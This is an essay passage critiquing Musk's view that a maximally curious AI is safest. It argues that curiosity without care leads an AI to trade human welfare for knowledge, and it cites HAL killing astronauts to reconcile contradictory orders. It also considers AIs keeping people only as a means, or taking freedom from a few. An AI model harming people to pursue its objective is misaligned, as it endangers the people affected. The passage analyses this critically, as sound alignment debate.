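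Caring about people may also make someone curious about them. Parents want to know how their child's day went because they love the child, and a good doctor asks questions because she wants the patient to recover. This alone would produce a correlation between curiosity and care. Humans probably care about one another partly because they descend from animals that raised helpless young and lived in groups. A training process that rewards only discovery includes nothing comparable.

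### Curiosity as one value among several

Developers can give an AI other goals besides curiosity. Alexander himself calls understanding the universe an admirable goal, as long as it isn't the whole plan. An AI that cared about people would have to find out what they need, and curiosity would help it do that.

But the AI's concern for people would have to be strong enough to outweigh its curiosity. Suppose an AI values each unit of knowledge at 1 and each unit of human welfare at $w$. An experiment would yield 10 units of knowledge and reduce human welfare by 4 units. The AI runs it if $10 > 4w$, or $w < 2.5$. Making the AI more curious without making it more caring amounts to lowering $w$, so for a given level of concern, the most curious AI is the most dangerous.

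Musk has himself added other values to curiosity, though he hasn't given up his original claim. In an interview with Nikhil Kamath of 30 November 2025, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribes, he named truth, beauty and curiosity as the things that matter most for AI. *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity* (The News International) quotes a clip that circulated in early 2026, in which he still says that "maximally curious AI is the safest AI".

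Musk's argument for truth is that an AI may go wrong if its makers force it to believe contradictory things. He often cites HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and to keep them from learning about it, and in Musk's reading it concludes that it has to deliver them dead. Honesty would make an AI easier to oversee. But only someone who cares about the astronauts would be appalled by HAL's solution. An AI that didn't care about them could kill them for some other reason, even if its orders were consistent.

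If an AI is to value beauty, somebody has to decide whose sense of beauty it will have, which is the same question Musk raised about morality. Valuing beauty also wouldn't obviously lead the AI to protect people, since many people find deserts beautiful because they are empty.

In the February 2026 interview, Musk argued that an AI with xAI's mission of understanding the universe should spread intelligence and consciousness, because understanding requires both curiosity and someone to do the understanding. In his view, the AI would also support humanity's expansion, because it would be curious about where humanity will go. Yet when Patel asked whether a chimpanzee reserve was the best people could hope for, Musk said that he would tell Grok, "Don't forget to expand human consciousness." He wouldn't need to give that reminder if the mission reliably led an AI to support humanity's expansion.

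In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) calls Musk's ideas about alignment "confused at best". He also reports that xAI's former safety team had left, and that Musk responded by saying safety was everyone's job there. If so, few people at xAI worked mainly on finding out whether Grok was acquiring the values its mission calls for.

Musk discussed curiosity again in an October 2026 podcast with his biographer Walter Isaacson. According to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he said that the most important principle was to pursue truth and build in curiosity about everything, so that an AI would see human civilization as a valuable sample. He compared people's future to that of chimpanzees in a reserve, and said the AI would observe people from a distance and not try to rule them. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people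 will find ways to be happy’* reports that he also joked, "I hope AI is nice to us." An AI that saw civilization as a valuable sample would probably preserve it, but Musk evidently did not take for granted that it would also be nice to people.

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026) reports that Musk also suggested, in an interview with Tablet magazine on 1 December 2026, that people could serve as a safeguard if digital minds proved fragile. This gives an AI a reason to keep people that doesn't depend on how interesting they are, but it values them only as a means. The reason disappears once the AI has a more reliable backup, and until then it only justifies keeping as many people as the job requires.

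The other suggestion departs much further from the 2023 claim. In the Chinese version of the Tablet interview, Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk proposes that an AI's objective could be to maximize the combined freedom of action of all people. Unlike curiosity, this goal refers directly to people and gives the AI a reason to treat them well in at least one respect. Like the rewards for another agent's range of choices, it can conflict with what people want, since they sometimes want things that reduce their options. And because it adds up everyone's freedom, the AI could take freedom from a few people if that gave more to the rest.
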